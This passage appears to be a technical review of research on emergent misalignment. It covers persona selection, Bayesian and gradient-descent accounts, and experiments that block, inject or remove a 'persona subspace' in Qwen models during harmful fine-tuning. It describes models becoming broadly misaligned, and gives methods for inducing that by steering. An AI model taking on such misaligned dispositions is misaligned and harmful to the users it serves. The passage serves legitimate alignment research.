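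One of the post's authors replied that it was hard to tell whether this describes a more misaligned Assistant or a system that personas explain less and less. He suggested thinking of the result as a descendant of the Assistant that no longer resembles any character in the pretraining data, much as mammals' forelimbs have diverged from those of their common ancestor. Persona selection would then describe the start of post-training better than its end. The authors accept that this could happen, but they didn't find that personas became a weaker guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

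Fine-tuning on a few thousand bad answers is a far smaller intervention than the training in that scenario, so it is less likely to distort a character beyond recognition. This should therefore be the case where persona selection is most likely to hold.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The claim that training examples act as evidence has a precise form in Bayes' rule. If hypothesis $k$ starts with probability $\pi_k$ and gives each training reply the probability $\ell_k$, then after $n$ such replies its probability is

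$$P_k(n) = \frac{\pi_k\,\ell_k^{\,n}}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\ell_j^{\,n}}.$$

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are three hypotheses about what kind of programmer the Assistant is: careful with probability 0.99, careless with probability 0.009 and malicious with probability 0.001. When a user makes an ordinary request, the careful programmer writes vulnerable code with probability 0.05, the careless one with probability 0.5 and the malicious one with probability 0.9.

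After five vulnerable examples, the numerators are

$$0.99\times 0.05^5 \approx 0.0000003,\qquad 0.009\times 0.5^5 \approx 0.000281,\qquad 0.001\times 0.9^5 \approx 0.000590.$$

Dividing each by their sum gives the malicious programmer about 68% and the careless one 32%. The careful programmer's share has fallen from 99% to almost zero.

| Vulnerable examples | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
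| 0 | 99.0% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 90.2% | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 56.9% | 36.9% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 32.3% | 67.7% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 2.5% | 97.5% |

The careless hypothesis starts out nine times as probable as the malicious one. Each example multiplies the odds of malicious against careless by $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, so after four examples the malicious hypothesis is the more probable of the two.

If the user asked for vulnerable code, say for a security course, all three programmers would supply it about equally often. The likelihoods then cancel, so the probabilities stay at 99%, 0.9% and 0.1% however many examples follow. This is the Bayesian explanation for the results of Betley and colleagues' educational control, and of later training prompts that openly request the bad behaviour.

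The cancellation has to be nearly exact, though. If the careful programmer complied with probability 0.89 and the malicious one with 0.90, the malicious hypothesis would overtake the careful one after about 620 examples, and the original dataset had 6,000. Over that many examples, a strict Bayesian learner would become nearly certain of malice even if each one favored it only slightly. The explanation is more useful as a rough guide to which examples carry a lot of evidence than as a calculation.

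### Whether the hypothesis predicted the result

One commenter objected that many of the post's examples would have fitted the hypothesis just as well if the results had been the opposite. Well-meaning people who don't know better write most insecure code. If training on it had left models harmless, the commenter argued, supporters would have said that the network correctly inferred that the programmer was incompetent.

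In the worked example, if the careless programmer writes vulnerable code as often as the malicious one, the examples are no evidence for one over the other, and the odds stay at nine to one in favor of the careless programmer. The malicious hypothesis then settles at 10% instead of approaching 100%, though this is still a hundred times its starting value of 0.1%.

Replying to a comment on the post, one co-author similarly argued that the hypothesis requires only more malicious behaviour than in the original model, and that even misaligned models behave maliciously in a minority of answers. He also argued that the training code does not look like ordinary carelessness. He estimated that about one example in six opens a file to every user of the machine without any request to do so. The commenter answered that real developers do this too, to get rid of error messages.

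The dispute depends on what pretraining text implies about people who write such code, which nobody in the exchange measured. The commenter also asked for surprising predictions made in advance, since explanations after the fact are easy to find. This is fair, because the author acknowledged that emergent misalignment was one of the results that had persuaded him to think in terms of personas, so it can't also be an independent test of the hypothesis. The bird names are better evidence, and the commenter admitted they are harder to explain away, because few people today use archaic names for birds.

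### Why gradient descent need not follow Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each in whatever direction makes the training replies more probable. It does not compute Bayes' rule, so the outcome can differ from the Bayesian one even in a network built to suit the hypothesis.

Imagine a network that contains the same three programmers as fixed parts and mixes them with weights $w_k$, which it computes from adjustable scores $\theta_k$:

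$$w_k = \frac{e^{\theta_k}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j}}, \qquad p(\text{reply}) = \sum_k w_k\,\ell_k.$$

The gradient of the log-probability of a reply with respect to each score is

$$\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial \theta_k} = \frac{w_k\,\ell_k}{p} - w_k,$$

which is the Bayesian probability after seeing the reply minus the weight before. For the first vulnerable example, this gives $-0.088$ for the careful programmer, $+0.073$ for the careless one and $+0.015$ for the malicious one. Gradient descent pushes up the careless score nearly five times as hard as the malicious score, although the malicious programmer predicts the reply better, because the push depends on how much weight a hypothesis already has.

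If each score moves by exactly its gradient, the malicious programmer's weight rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, whereas Bayes' rule would raise it to 1.6%. With repeated small steps, the careless programmer becomes dominant first, and the malicious one's weight grows only slowly. The same characters and evidence can therefore produce mostly incompetence under gradient updates and mostly malice under Bayes' rule.

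Real fine-tuning departs further from Bayes' rule. It can alter the characters as well as their weights, such as by making the careless programmer crueller. As another reply under the post noted, it usually gives each new example much more influence than a pretraining document had. A second pass through the same data changes the weights again, although it contains no new evidence, and the result depends on the learning rate and on which matrices may change. The response is also slower than in the invented example, since models trained on 500 unique insecure examples showed little misalignment. Either different likelihoods or small gradient steps could explain this.

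None of this shows that persona selection is wrong. The Bayesian version predicts which way training should push a model, but not how far the model will move or which of several suitable characters it will adopt. The results from the framing control and the bird names are consistent with the predicted direction.

### The argument from adapter size

The small size of rank-one adapters suggests a more direct argument for selection. A model with such an adapter can describe a Ponzi scheme, praise a dictator and give a bored spouse dangerous advice, all in fluent English. This requires grammar, history and some understanding of what harms people. The adapter's 18,944 trained numbers are too few to hold all this, so the knowledge and fluency must already have been in the frozen weights, and the adapter can only have changed how the model uses them.

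That much is sound, but it follows from the training data more than from the adapter's size. The medical dataset contains no lessons on Ponzi schemes or dictators, so a model couldn't have learned about them from it even if training had changed all 14.7 billion weights. The adapter's small size does limit how much new machinery training could have added. Whatever training built had to fit into one matrix, as a single output direction and a rule for how strongly to use it at each token.

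The next step is to conclude that the adapter selects a character. Here the numbers are less helpful than they look. Stored at 16 bits each, the trained numbers occupy

$$18{,}944 \times 16 = 303{,}104 \text{ bits} = 37{,}888 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 38 kilobytes. Plain text of that length runs to some 6,000 words, enough for a detailed description of a new character. Picking one character from a list of a billion takes only about 30 bits, so the adapter has roughly ten thousand times the capacity that pure selection would need. The true capacity is lower, since many different settings of the numbers have nearly the same effect and the adapter can write in only one direction. Still, an adapter that is tiny compared with the model is not tiny compared with the choice it supposedly makes.

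Erosion of the assistant's habits, or a stronger general tendency towards harmful text, might also need very few numbers.

### Small adapters that improve reasoning

Studies show that small adapters are very good at changing a model's mathematical reasoning, which has little to do with character. If small size were a sign of character selection, they should be less good at such changes.

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 worked solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-one adapters on all seven matrices in every layer.

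| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (maths problems) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (reasoning benchmark) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The lowest share, 73%, is also the least certain because it represents only eight extra problems out of a possible eleven. The AIME scores match 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30. Each adapter has rank one, but there are 448 of them. Together they have several million trained parameters, which is just under 0.03% of the number in the model but hundreds of times the size of the single adapter that causes emergent misalignment.

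Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much smaller. Even a rank-one adapter needs as many numbers as its matrix has inputs and outputs together, so they devised a method, TinyLoRA, that avoids this minimum:

$$\Delta W = U\,\Sigma\,M\,V^{\top}, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u.$$

Here $\Delta W$ is the update added to the original matrix $W$. The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ describe the strongest directions in which $W$ already acts (the main experiments keep two), and the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers $v_i$, which many matrices can share. The update may therefore change much of the network with only a handful of trainable numbers.

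Reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, from 76% to 91% by training just 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Training 120 numbers raised it to 95%, and training even one raised it by about four points.

Some of the 15-point gain may come from presenting answers in the expected form, since the starting score varies with the training and testing setup. In the paper's comparison on harder problems, which uses a different setup, the same untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, twelve points higher, and training 13 numbers raises it only to 91.8%. The harder problems give clearer evidence of what 13 numbers can achieve. The average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so 13 numbers achieved about two thirds of the full gain.

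Morris and colleagues theorize that the model already has the knowledge to solve the problems and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers. This fits their findings that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to their best performance, and that Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar view with larger adapters. Rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices, trained on only 100 problems to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning, matched that model's accuracy on two maths benchmarks in all four pairs of models tested.

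Since 26 bytes can't contain a method for solving word problems, the argument that small adapters draw on latent abilities is at least as strong for arithmetic as for malice. But it isn't evidence that a character organises those abilities. A defender of persona selection could reply that the adapters select a more patient and careful problem-solver, and Marks and colleagues do allow that the network can learn new skills as facts about the Assistant. But if every improvement counts as a change of character, adapter size can't distinguish selection from any other use of existing abilities.

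The text that activates the adapters is more informative than their size. Ward and colleagues looked at the text that most activated each of their 448 components. One responds to the word "Wait", another to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in a molecule. These look like parts of a procedure rather than personality traits. However, a language model wrote the labels, and it classified only 22% of the components as having one clear meaning. Steering with the directions was also inconclusive. Effects appeared only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to interrupt itself and backtrack.

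When Morris and colleagues used supervised training on written solutions, they got 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. They estimate that supervised updates have to be 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They hypothesize that a written answer, unlike a score, doesn't identify what was good about the answer, so the model also has to absorb irrelevant detail. The rank-one adapters that cause emergent misalignment were also trained on written replies. Some of their 18,944 numbers may therefore encode the tone and format of medical advice, and the part responsible for the misalignment could be much smaller.

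A better test of selection would hold the adapter's size fixed and vary the character. Researchers could train one set of adapters towards a familiar type, such as a swindler, and another towards an arbitrary mixture of traits that rarely occur together in text. If training selects from characters learned in pretraining, the familiar type should need fewer examples or fewer trained numbers. If a 38-kilobyte adapter can produce both equally well, training is probably combining traits rather than selecting an existing character.

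### Whether the broad solution is easier to learn

Neither Bayes' rule nor adapter size explains why a model trained on bad medical advice becomes broadly misaligned instead of learning only to give bad medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt report that Soligo and colleagues addressed this question in a 2026 paper, where they present broad misalignment as the solution with the lower loss, meaning that it fits the training examples better than the narrow solution does. Drake and Eberstadt also cite a finding by Minegishi and colleagues that the proximity of features inside the model predicts whether emergent misalignment appears.

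The formula for a rank-one adapter gives one possible reason why the narrow solution might be less efficient than the broad one. The adapter adds $\alpha\,(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the residual stream. To be harmful only about medicine, it needs a vector $a$ for which $a\cdot x$ is large on medical text and close to zero on everything else. But every training example is about medicine, so training does not push $a\cdot x$ towards zero on other text. For this reason alone, the broad solution would do no worse in training than the narrow one. It could do better if having to recognise medicine reduces how strongly an adapter of limited size can promote harmful advice.

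A reply to Marks and colleagues' post suggests a similar idea, that gradient descent learns as little as possible and so ends up at the nearest and most common source of text that would have produced the training data. On that view, emergent misalignment occurs because a generally malicious writer is nearer to the original model than one who is malicious about only one subject.

The lower-loss claim is therefore more an explanation of selection than a rival to it, because it gives a reason why training would produce the change inside the model that selection describes. If pretraining has left a ready-made representation of a malicious writer, strengthening it is an easy way to make harmful replies more probable, as the OpenAI study found with its "toxic persona" feature. Drake and Eberstadt measured how much their own misalignment direction helps to reduce the loss on four datasets. Ranking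 the datasets by this measure gave exactly the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

But a lower loss doesn't require a character, so the claim is compatible with the erosion and by-product accounts too.

The claim conflicts with the strictly Bayesian version of persona selection, in which misalignment is broad because of what the examples imply about their author. On that version, the same examples should have the same broad effect whichever weights training may change. But if misalignment is broad because the narrow solution takes more capacity to learn, a method with more freedom to change the model could learn that solution, and the broad misalignment should shrink. Drake and Eberstadt take this second view, regarding the misaligned persona as a shortcut that reduces the loss when capacity is scarce and becomes redundant when it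 is plentiful.

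## A persona subspace found before training: the blocking and injection tests of July 2026

If fine-tuning selects a character that a model has already learned, the model must represent that character before the harmful training begins. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* describes the process as a reweighting, which also requires the character to be there already. The by-product account does not require this, because the broad damage could come entirely from the weight changes.

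Most searches for a misalignment direction can't test this prediction, because they start from a model that is already misaligned. Even when trained models share a very similar direction, that doesn't show whether it mattered before training. Nadaf instead extracted a candidate subspace from the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and saved it to disk before fine-tuning the model to see whether broad misalignment depends on it.

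### Reading one answer as two speakers

Nadaf first had the model answer a question under a neutral system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation). He then fed that answer back to the model twice, without having it generate any new text. In one pass, the system prompt described the speaker in terms such as "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and in the other it described a careful and helpful writer. An automatic check confirmed that the answer tokens were identical in both passes.

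For question $p$ and layer $\ell$, he averaged the residual stream over the answer tokens in each pass and took the difference:

$$\delta_{p,\ell} = \bar h^{\text{reckless}}_{p,\ell} - \bar h^{\text{careful}}_{p,\ell}.$$

Since the answer's words are the same, this difference must come from what the model has read about the speaker.

He used 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code), with a differently worded pair of descriptions for each question, and recorded 24 middle layers. This gave 288 difference vectors per domain. The four directions that captured most of their combined squared length became that domain's rank-4 subspace.

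Any chat model that follows instructions about its role must have some difference of this kind. The more informative questions are whether the difference is similar across domains and whether harmful fine-tuning uses it.

### Overlap between domains and with style

Nadaf measured the overlap of two rank-4 subspaces by pairing their directions as closely as possible and averaging the squared cosines of the four angles:

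$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i.$$

For example, two adjoining walls of a room are two-dimensional planes with an overlap of 0.5. They share the vertical direction, which contributes a squared cosine of 1, and their horizontal directions are at right angles, which contributes 0. The overlap is the average of these two values.

Overlap between domains averaged 0.513 across the six pairs, with a range of 0.479 to 0.545. Two random rank-4 subspaces would overlap by $4/5120 = 0.00078$, about 657 times less than that average. Code, the domain of the original result, overlapped with the other domains almost as much as they did with one another.

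The comparison with random subspaces exaggerates the importance of this overlap. Nadaf extracted further subspaces in the same way from prompts that changed the writing style, such as formal versus casual, and from prompts that changed the subject. The average overlap was 0.801 for the style subspaces and 0.455 for the topic subspaces. Even the topic overlap is nearly 600 times the random level, probably because activations vary mostly along a few directions. The persona subspaces overlap only 0.06 more than the topic ones, though this gap is unlikely to be chance ($p = 0.0017$).

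Nadaf argues that style scores highest because formal writing looks much the same in medicine as in code. He therefore tested whether the persona subspace is part of the style subspace. For persona, style and topic, he combined the four domain subspaces into a shared core of rank 8, then measured the overlap between cores. The overlap was 0.182 between persona and style and 0.097 between persona and topic, so about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core and 90% outside the topic core. Before the run, he had set 0.30 as the maximum acceptable overlap.

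However, an average over eight directions can hide a close match in one of them. The squared cosines average 0.182, so they add up to about 1.5, and Nadaf reports that only the first one or two matches are appreciable. The persona and style cores must therefore largely share at least one direction. If that direction is also the strongest persona direction, style could matter more than the 82% suggests.

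The study also does not compare two harmless characters, such as a shy speaker and a boastful one, so it does not rule out that the subspace represents how much harm to expect from an answer, whoever is speaking.

### Blocking the subspace during training

For the main tests, Nadaf extracted a separate version of the subspace at each of layers 18, 24 and 30, with up to four directions per layer. If these directions are the columns of a matrix $Q$, blocking replaces the residual stream $h$ at every token with

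$$h - QQ^{\top}h.$$

This operation sets at most four coordinates to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. He applied it on every pass while training rank-32 adapters on 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. It also stops the training signal from flowing back to earlier layers through the removed directions.

He turned the blocking off before testing, so the tests measured what the weights had learned. He collected 700 answers from each model across the eight original questions and 75 others, and repeated the main conditions with three training seeds. Each misalignment rate is the share of misaligned answers averaged over the 83 questions, excluding answers on the training topic.

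The rate of misaligned answers after ordinary fine-tuning was 27.7% (95% interval 21.3% to 34.6%). Blocking the persona subspace reduced it to zero across all 83 questions, while blocking a random subspace of the same rank left it at 27.5%.

The judge's coarse scores make the exact rates unreliable but can't explain so large a drop. Blocking also raised the mean alignment score from 34.0 to 93.4 and mean coherence from 85.9 to 96.3.

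The result held when Nadaf changed the training. After a second pass through the financial data, the rate was 0.02% with blocking and 25.3% without. On the extreme-sports data it was 0.0% with blocking and 25.9% without.

The random control is weaker than it looks because removing a random four-dimensional subspace barely changes the activations. Such a subspace contains only about 0.08% of the squared length of a typical vector, and the persona subspace contains considerably more. The control shows that removing just any four directions doesn't produce the effect, but removing four other directions that the model uses heavily might also prevent misalignment. Nadaf acknowledges that he did not run a control matched for how much of the activations it removes. He had already extracted style and topic subspaces, and blocking those would have been a harder test.

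The strongest persona direction has an average cosine of 0.565 with the direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, so about a third of its squared length lies along that direction. Blocking might therefore have worked by interfering with the assistant in general. To check this, Nadaf removed the overlap from the persona subspace and blocked only what remained. The misalignment rate was still 0.0%, so the overlap is not needed for the effect.

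### The narrow lesson also disappeared

Blocking also stopped the model from learning its narrow task. Nadaf measured this learning as the share of coherent answers on the training topic that scored below 50 for alignment. The share fell from 0.902 to 0.000, although he had required it to stay within five percentage points.

This makes the main result much harder to interpret. A model that has not learned to give reckless financial advice has no harmful lesson to generalise, so the by-product account can explain the result as well as selection can.

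Nadaf suggests that reckless financial advice is part of the broader disposition, so removing one necessarily removes the other. The persona selection hypothesis predicts this, but he can't rule out that blocking left the model less able to represent characters in general. He had a test for this, which measures whether a model can still write villains' dialogue and other harmful text in character, but he did not run it on the blocked model.

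His measure of the narrow task also depends on the same alignment score as the main result. Anything that raises this score across all topics will make a model trained on bad advice appear to have lost its task. A model trained on good medical advice kept its task completely under blocking, but success for that model meant a score of 50 or more, so a general rise in alignment would have produced that result too.

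Because the blocking was turned off before the tests, another explanation is possible. Blocking removes the careful end of the contrast as well as the reckless end, so the model might have learned to give bad advice while the careful signal was missing, then behaved well when that signal returned. Testing the trained model with the blocking still on would check this, but Nadaf reports no such test.

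A similar experiment by Drake and Eberstadt had a more selective effect. According to Nadaf's summary, they removed their persona direction throughout low-rank training on insecure code, and the misalignment rate fell from 4.75% to 1.6% while the model kept its narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction instead gave a rate of 4.4%. This is better evidence that training can teach the narrow task without the broad misalignment, although the rates are low. But they found their direction by contrasting the answers of models that were already misaligned, so the experiment is weaker evidence for a structure that existed before training.

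Pushing activations away from a persona direction during training can increase misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tried this while fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, and the misalignment rate rose from about 24% to 51%. Pushing along a random direction lowered it. They think training compensated for the push. Suppose training favours a value of 3 along the direction and the experimenter always subtracts 5. The weights can learn to produce 8, and that 8 remains when the subtraction stops. A larger value can't offset projection in this way, because projection sets the value to zero however large it was. The experiment used one training run per condition, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

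### Adding the subspace to the untouched model

Nadaf also tried to induce misalignment without any fine-tuning. At layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original chat model, he added a multiple of the strongest persona direction $\hat u_\ell$ at every token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s_\ell\, \hat u_\ell.$$

$s_\ell$ is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer, so a dose of $\alpha = 0.3$ adds a vector 30% as long as a typical activation. The rates in the table are based on the same 83 questions and counting rule as the blocking test.

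| Dose | Misalignment rate, persona direction | Misalignment rate, random direction | Coherent answers, persona direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.15 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.20 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 19.8% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 0.30 | 45.4% | 0.0% | 98.1% |

At a dose of 0.30, the model that had not been fine-tuned became more misaligned than the fine-tuned one, whose rate was 27.7%. At 0.50, the measured rate fell to 5.4%, but only because fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent. About 87% of the coherent answers were misaligned.

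The rate depends on the counting rule. At a dose of 0.30, the same 700 answers give a rate of 58.3% if every answer has equal weight and answers on the training topic are included. The rate increases with dose under either rule, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the effect differed greatly between questions.

Unlike the steering vectors of Cao and colleagues, this one was derived without a harmful fine-tune. It came from system prompts that describe a reckless speaker, so adding it probably works much like giving the model such a prompt, which makes its effect less surprising. The test establishes that the unmodified chat model already contains a direction that can cause broad misbehaviour, but it can't establish that fine-tuning causes misbehaviour through the same direction. A style vector at the same doses would also be a more demanding comparison than the random vector.

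### Removing the subspace after training

The most direct check on a finished model is to remove the subspace while the model writes its answers. When Nadaf did this to one of the published misaligned models, the misalignment rate fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a relative reduction of 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). When a random subspace was removed instead, the rate was 28.2%.

So the subspace contributes to a fine-tuned model's misalignment, but most of the misalignment remains without it. In their own experiment, Soligo and colleagues had removed most of the misalignment with a single direction computed from a model that was already misaligned. The two experiments used different questions, so their results aren't strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that fine-tuning produces activity that a subspace extracted beforehand does not fully capture.

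Nadaf's two possible explanations are that fine-tuning also causes misbehaviour through other routes and that removing the subspace is less effective at this stage. The second is plausible because he removed it at only three layers. The layers after 30 can write to it again, and training has already changed the weights in whatever way produces the harmful answers.

### Why filtering the weight updates did nothing

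Nadaf next tried to keep the subspace out of the weights instead of the activations. He trained adapters only on the two matrices in each layer that write directly to the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP's down-projection. At each training step he removed the persona directions from the gradient of the adapter's output matrix $B$, to stop the adapter from learning to write along them.

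The adapters' misalignment rate was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. They still performed the narrow task with the filter, scoring 0.819, compared with 0.801 without it.

This is possible because an adapter can affect a direction without writing to it. Suppose an adapter adds $c\,b$ to the residual stream, where $b$ is at right angles to a persona direction $q$. A later layer might read along some vector $w$ and add $(w\cdot h)\,q$. The adapter's change then causes that layer to add an extra

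$$c\,(w\cdot b)\,q,$$

so the activations move along $q$ even though the adapter never wrote there. Blocking the activations removes this indirect contribution wherever it reaches a blocked layer, while filtering the gradient leaves it alone. The rank-one adapter of Soligo and colleagues also caused misalignment while writing almost at right angles to the misalignment direction.

In the reverse experiment, Nadaf kept only the part of the gradient inside the persona subspace. The misalignment rate was 11.5% and the narrow score was 0.507. Updates to the subspace can therefore produce some of the effect, though they aren't necessary for it. Nadaf didn't compare these results with updates confined to a random subspace of the same rank, so it is unclear how much of the 11.5% is specific to persona directions.

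He had slightly more success with a subspace built from the weight changes of the three published misaligned models. In ordinary fine-tuning, 17.1% of the squared size of the $B$ matrices fell in this rank-8 subspace, about a hundred times the share expected by chance. Blocking updates in this subspace lowered the misalignment rate only from 22.6% to 20.9%, but it had a much greater effect on the model's preference for writing harmful text in character over refusing or derailing, which fell from 9.31 to 3.50 nats. When he blocked a random subspace instead, the preference was 9.56 nats. This links the weight changes to the portrayal of bad characters, but because the subspace comes from models that were already misaligned, the result doesn't show that the subspace played this role before training.

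Nadaf also used these weight directions to test a strong version of the persona selection hypothesis, in which training can change the speaker without affecting the model's ordinary predictions. If that were true, moving the weights along some persona direction should barely change those predictions at first. He moved the original model's weights along each direction, measured how quickly its predictions diverged, and found no direction with this property. The divergence grew with the square of the distance, as it does along ordinary directions, and in total the predictions were about seven times as sensitive to movement along these directions as along random ones.

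### Three weight edits

Nadaf made three further attempts to edit weights directly. He evaluated them using the log-probabilities of fixed answers, without generating new answers, so they are less informative about behaviour than the blocking and injection tests.

One edit subtracted the part of each published adapter that writes into the persona subspace. This did not reduce broad misalignment more than it damaged the narrow task, but there was little reason to expect that it would, because the subtracted part made up only about 0.3% of the weight change.

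In another edit, Nadaf cleared the subspace from the outputs of the writing matrices at layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original chat model. He then injected the persona direction to test whether the edited model resisted it more. The model responded at the same dose as before, 0.15, and its response was about 1.2 times as steep. When he extracted the persona directions again, about 97% of their squared length lay in the subspace he had cleared. The edit changed only six of the model's 96 writing matrices, and the other 90 could still write to that subspace. Injection also adds the persona direction directly, so clearing those six matrices would not stop later layers from responding to it.

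The remaining edit was meant to separate a general tendency towards misalignment from the ability to portray a bad character. Nadaf took a direction that distinguishes a misaligned assistant from an aligned one and removed from it whatever distinguishes quoting a villain from quoting a neutral character. Removing the resulting direction from the same six matrices reduced the preference for misaligned answers by 0.23 nats and the preference for in-character harmful text by 0.46 nats. The difference between these reductions could be chance, so there is no sign that the edit removed the tendency while sparing the ability.

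All three edits assume that the weights produce a persona along the same directions in which it appears in the activations. The gradient filter had already cast doubt on that assumption, so the edits are better understood as one failed approach than as three independent failures. Only the adapter edit changed a misaligned model.

### Whether pretraining created the subspace

The subspace existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had already been through post-training. That earlier training could have created the contrast between careful and reckless speakers, or sharpened a weaker one from pretraining. The subspace's overlap with the assistant direction is consistent with either possibility. Blocking still works with the overlap removed, but this doesn't show where the rest of the subspace came from.

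Other studies provide indirect evidence for an earlier origin. Nadaf, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found directions for character traits early in a model's pretraining, and these could steer the model after post-training. But the cosine similarity between the early and final directions was only about 0.3, and the study did not test harmful fine-tuning.

Drake and Eberstadt compared eight fine-tuned models, some trained from a base model and others from a chat model. Broad misalignment was associated with movement along a persona direction rather than a general drift back towards the base model, which counts against the erosion account. They also found that a base model can contain the direction without coherently expressing it as misaligned behaviour, so its answers alone can't show whether pretraining created the direction.

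*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in their discussion of AI, and fine-tuned each on three narrow harmful datasets. All four became broadly misaligned every time, including those that had been least misaligned beforehand, and no pretraining condition consistently protected against this. If the relevant character came mainly from stories about dangerous AI, changing that material should have made more difference. The character could still have been learned in pretraining, though, because models can also learn about malicious people from crime novels and political speeches.

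Nadaf did not extract the subspace from a base model or from checkpoints between it and the chat model, and he considers this the most valuable measurement he left out. Because a base model does not reliably follow system prompts, one could describe the reckless and careful speakers in the introduction to a document, then compare the resulting subspace with the chat model's. Strong overlap would indicate that pretraining created much of the structure, while weak overlap would point to post-training.

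Similarity alone would not show that harmful training uses the part learned in pretraining. A test of that would block the base model's subspace while fine-tuning the chat model and, in a separate run, block a style subspace that accounts for as much of the activations. If only the first block prevented broad misalignment, and the model still learned its narrow task, the case for selection would be much stronger. The test would need repeating on other model families, because Nadaf's results come from a single preprint on one 14-billion-parameter model.

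## How adapter rank and full fine-tuning change the result

Nadaf, like most researchers before him, changed his model only through low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning can change a network in many more ways, but under the strictly Bayesian version of persona selection, this should make little difference if the training examples are the same. In the most detailed comparison, Drake and Eberstadt kept the training examples, starting weights and prompt format the same on Qwen2.5-32B and changed only the training method.

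### Misalignment by adapter rank

They trained the model on the 6,000 insecure-code examples with adapters of four different ranks and sampled 800 answers from each version to the eight original questions. Models trained on code often reply in code to questions unrelated to programming, and such replies rarely count as misaligned, so the table also gives the misalignment rate among coherent prose answers.

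| Adapter rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% | 3.2% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% | 1.4% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% | 5.4% |

Misalignment falls as rank rises in both columns, so the switch to answering in code can't explain the trend. Loss of coherence can't explain it either, since the answers become more coherent at higher ranks. Drake and Eberstadt add that models with higher-rank adapters learn the narrow skill better, but the evidence for this is weak because the share of insecure code is no higher at rank 32 than at rank 1.

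Each rank had only one training run. In the same study, one of the other low-rank runs on insecure code produced only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, so a rate near zero can also come from the random seed. The strength of the adapter update may also affect the result. Drake and Eberstadt scale the update by $\alpha/\sqrt{r}$. If they kept $\alpha$ at 64 for every rank, the factor was 64 at rank 1 and 8 at rank 64, so strength varied along with rank.

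In repeats of the series on the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank. A rank-one adapter can produce more misalignment than this in a 14-billion-parameter model. The Stanford students got 17.5% from one, but they trained it on bad medical advice and tested it at five times its trained strength.

Two other groups found the opposite trend. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, trained four chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples at a time. The misalignment rate, pooled over three datasets that included insecure code and bad medical advice, rose from 7% at rank 4 to 23% at rank 16 and 29% at rank 128. They also used one run per setting and excluded refusals, code and incoherent answers from the denominator.

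Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model to give racist answers about photographs of faces. They then asked it about unrelated pictures and had a judge score how misaligned the answers were, from 0 to 100. The average score for the worst of three answers to each question rose from 39 at rank 8 to 71 at rank 256. These scores are not misalignment rates.

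These results might be reconciled if a small adapter learns too little from a short training run to change the model much. Raising the rank may then increase every effect of training at first, including misalignment, and misalignment could fall with rank only once even the smallest adapter has learned enough. Comparing ranks at equal training loss would test this, but none of the three groups did so. So far, the decline with rank has been found in only one model trained on one dataset.

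### Full fine-tuning on the same code

Drake and Eberstadt compared rank-32 adapters with full fine-tuning in a separate experiment with more training runs. The misalignment rate was 3.41% with the adapters and 0.34% with full fine-tuning. These figures match 109 and 11 misaligned answers out of 3,200, or four runs of 800 answers each. The adapters also caused more misalignment when training started from the base model (1.84% against 0.06%), so the difference doesn't depend on starting from a post-trained model.

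They checked several ways full fine-tuning might merely have hidden the effect. Across different learning rates and one to three passes through the data, at most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned. Asking the programming version of the model to reason before each answer raised the share of answers written in prose from 26% to about 90%, and at most 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

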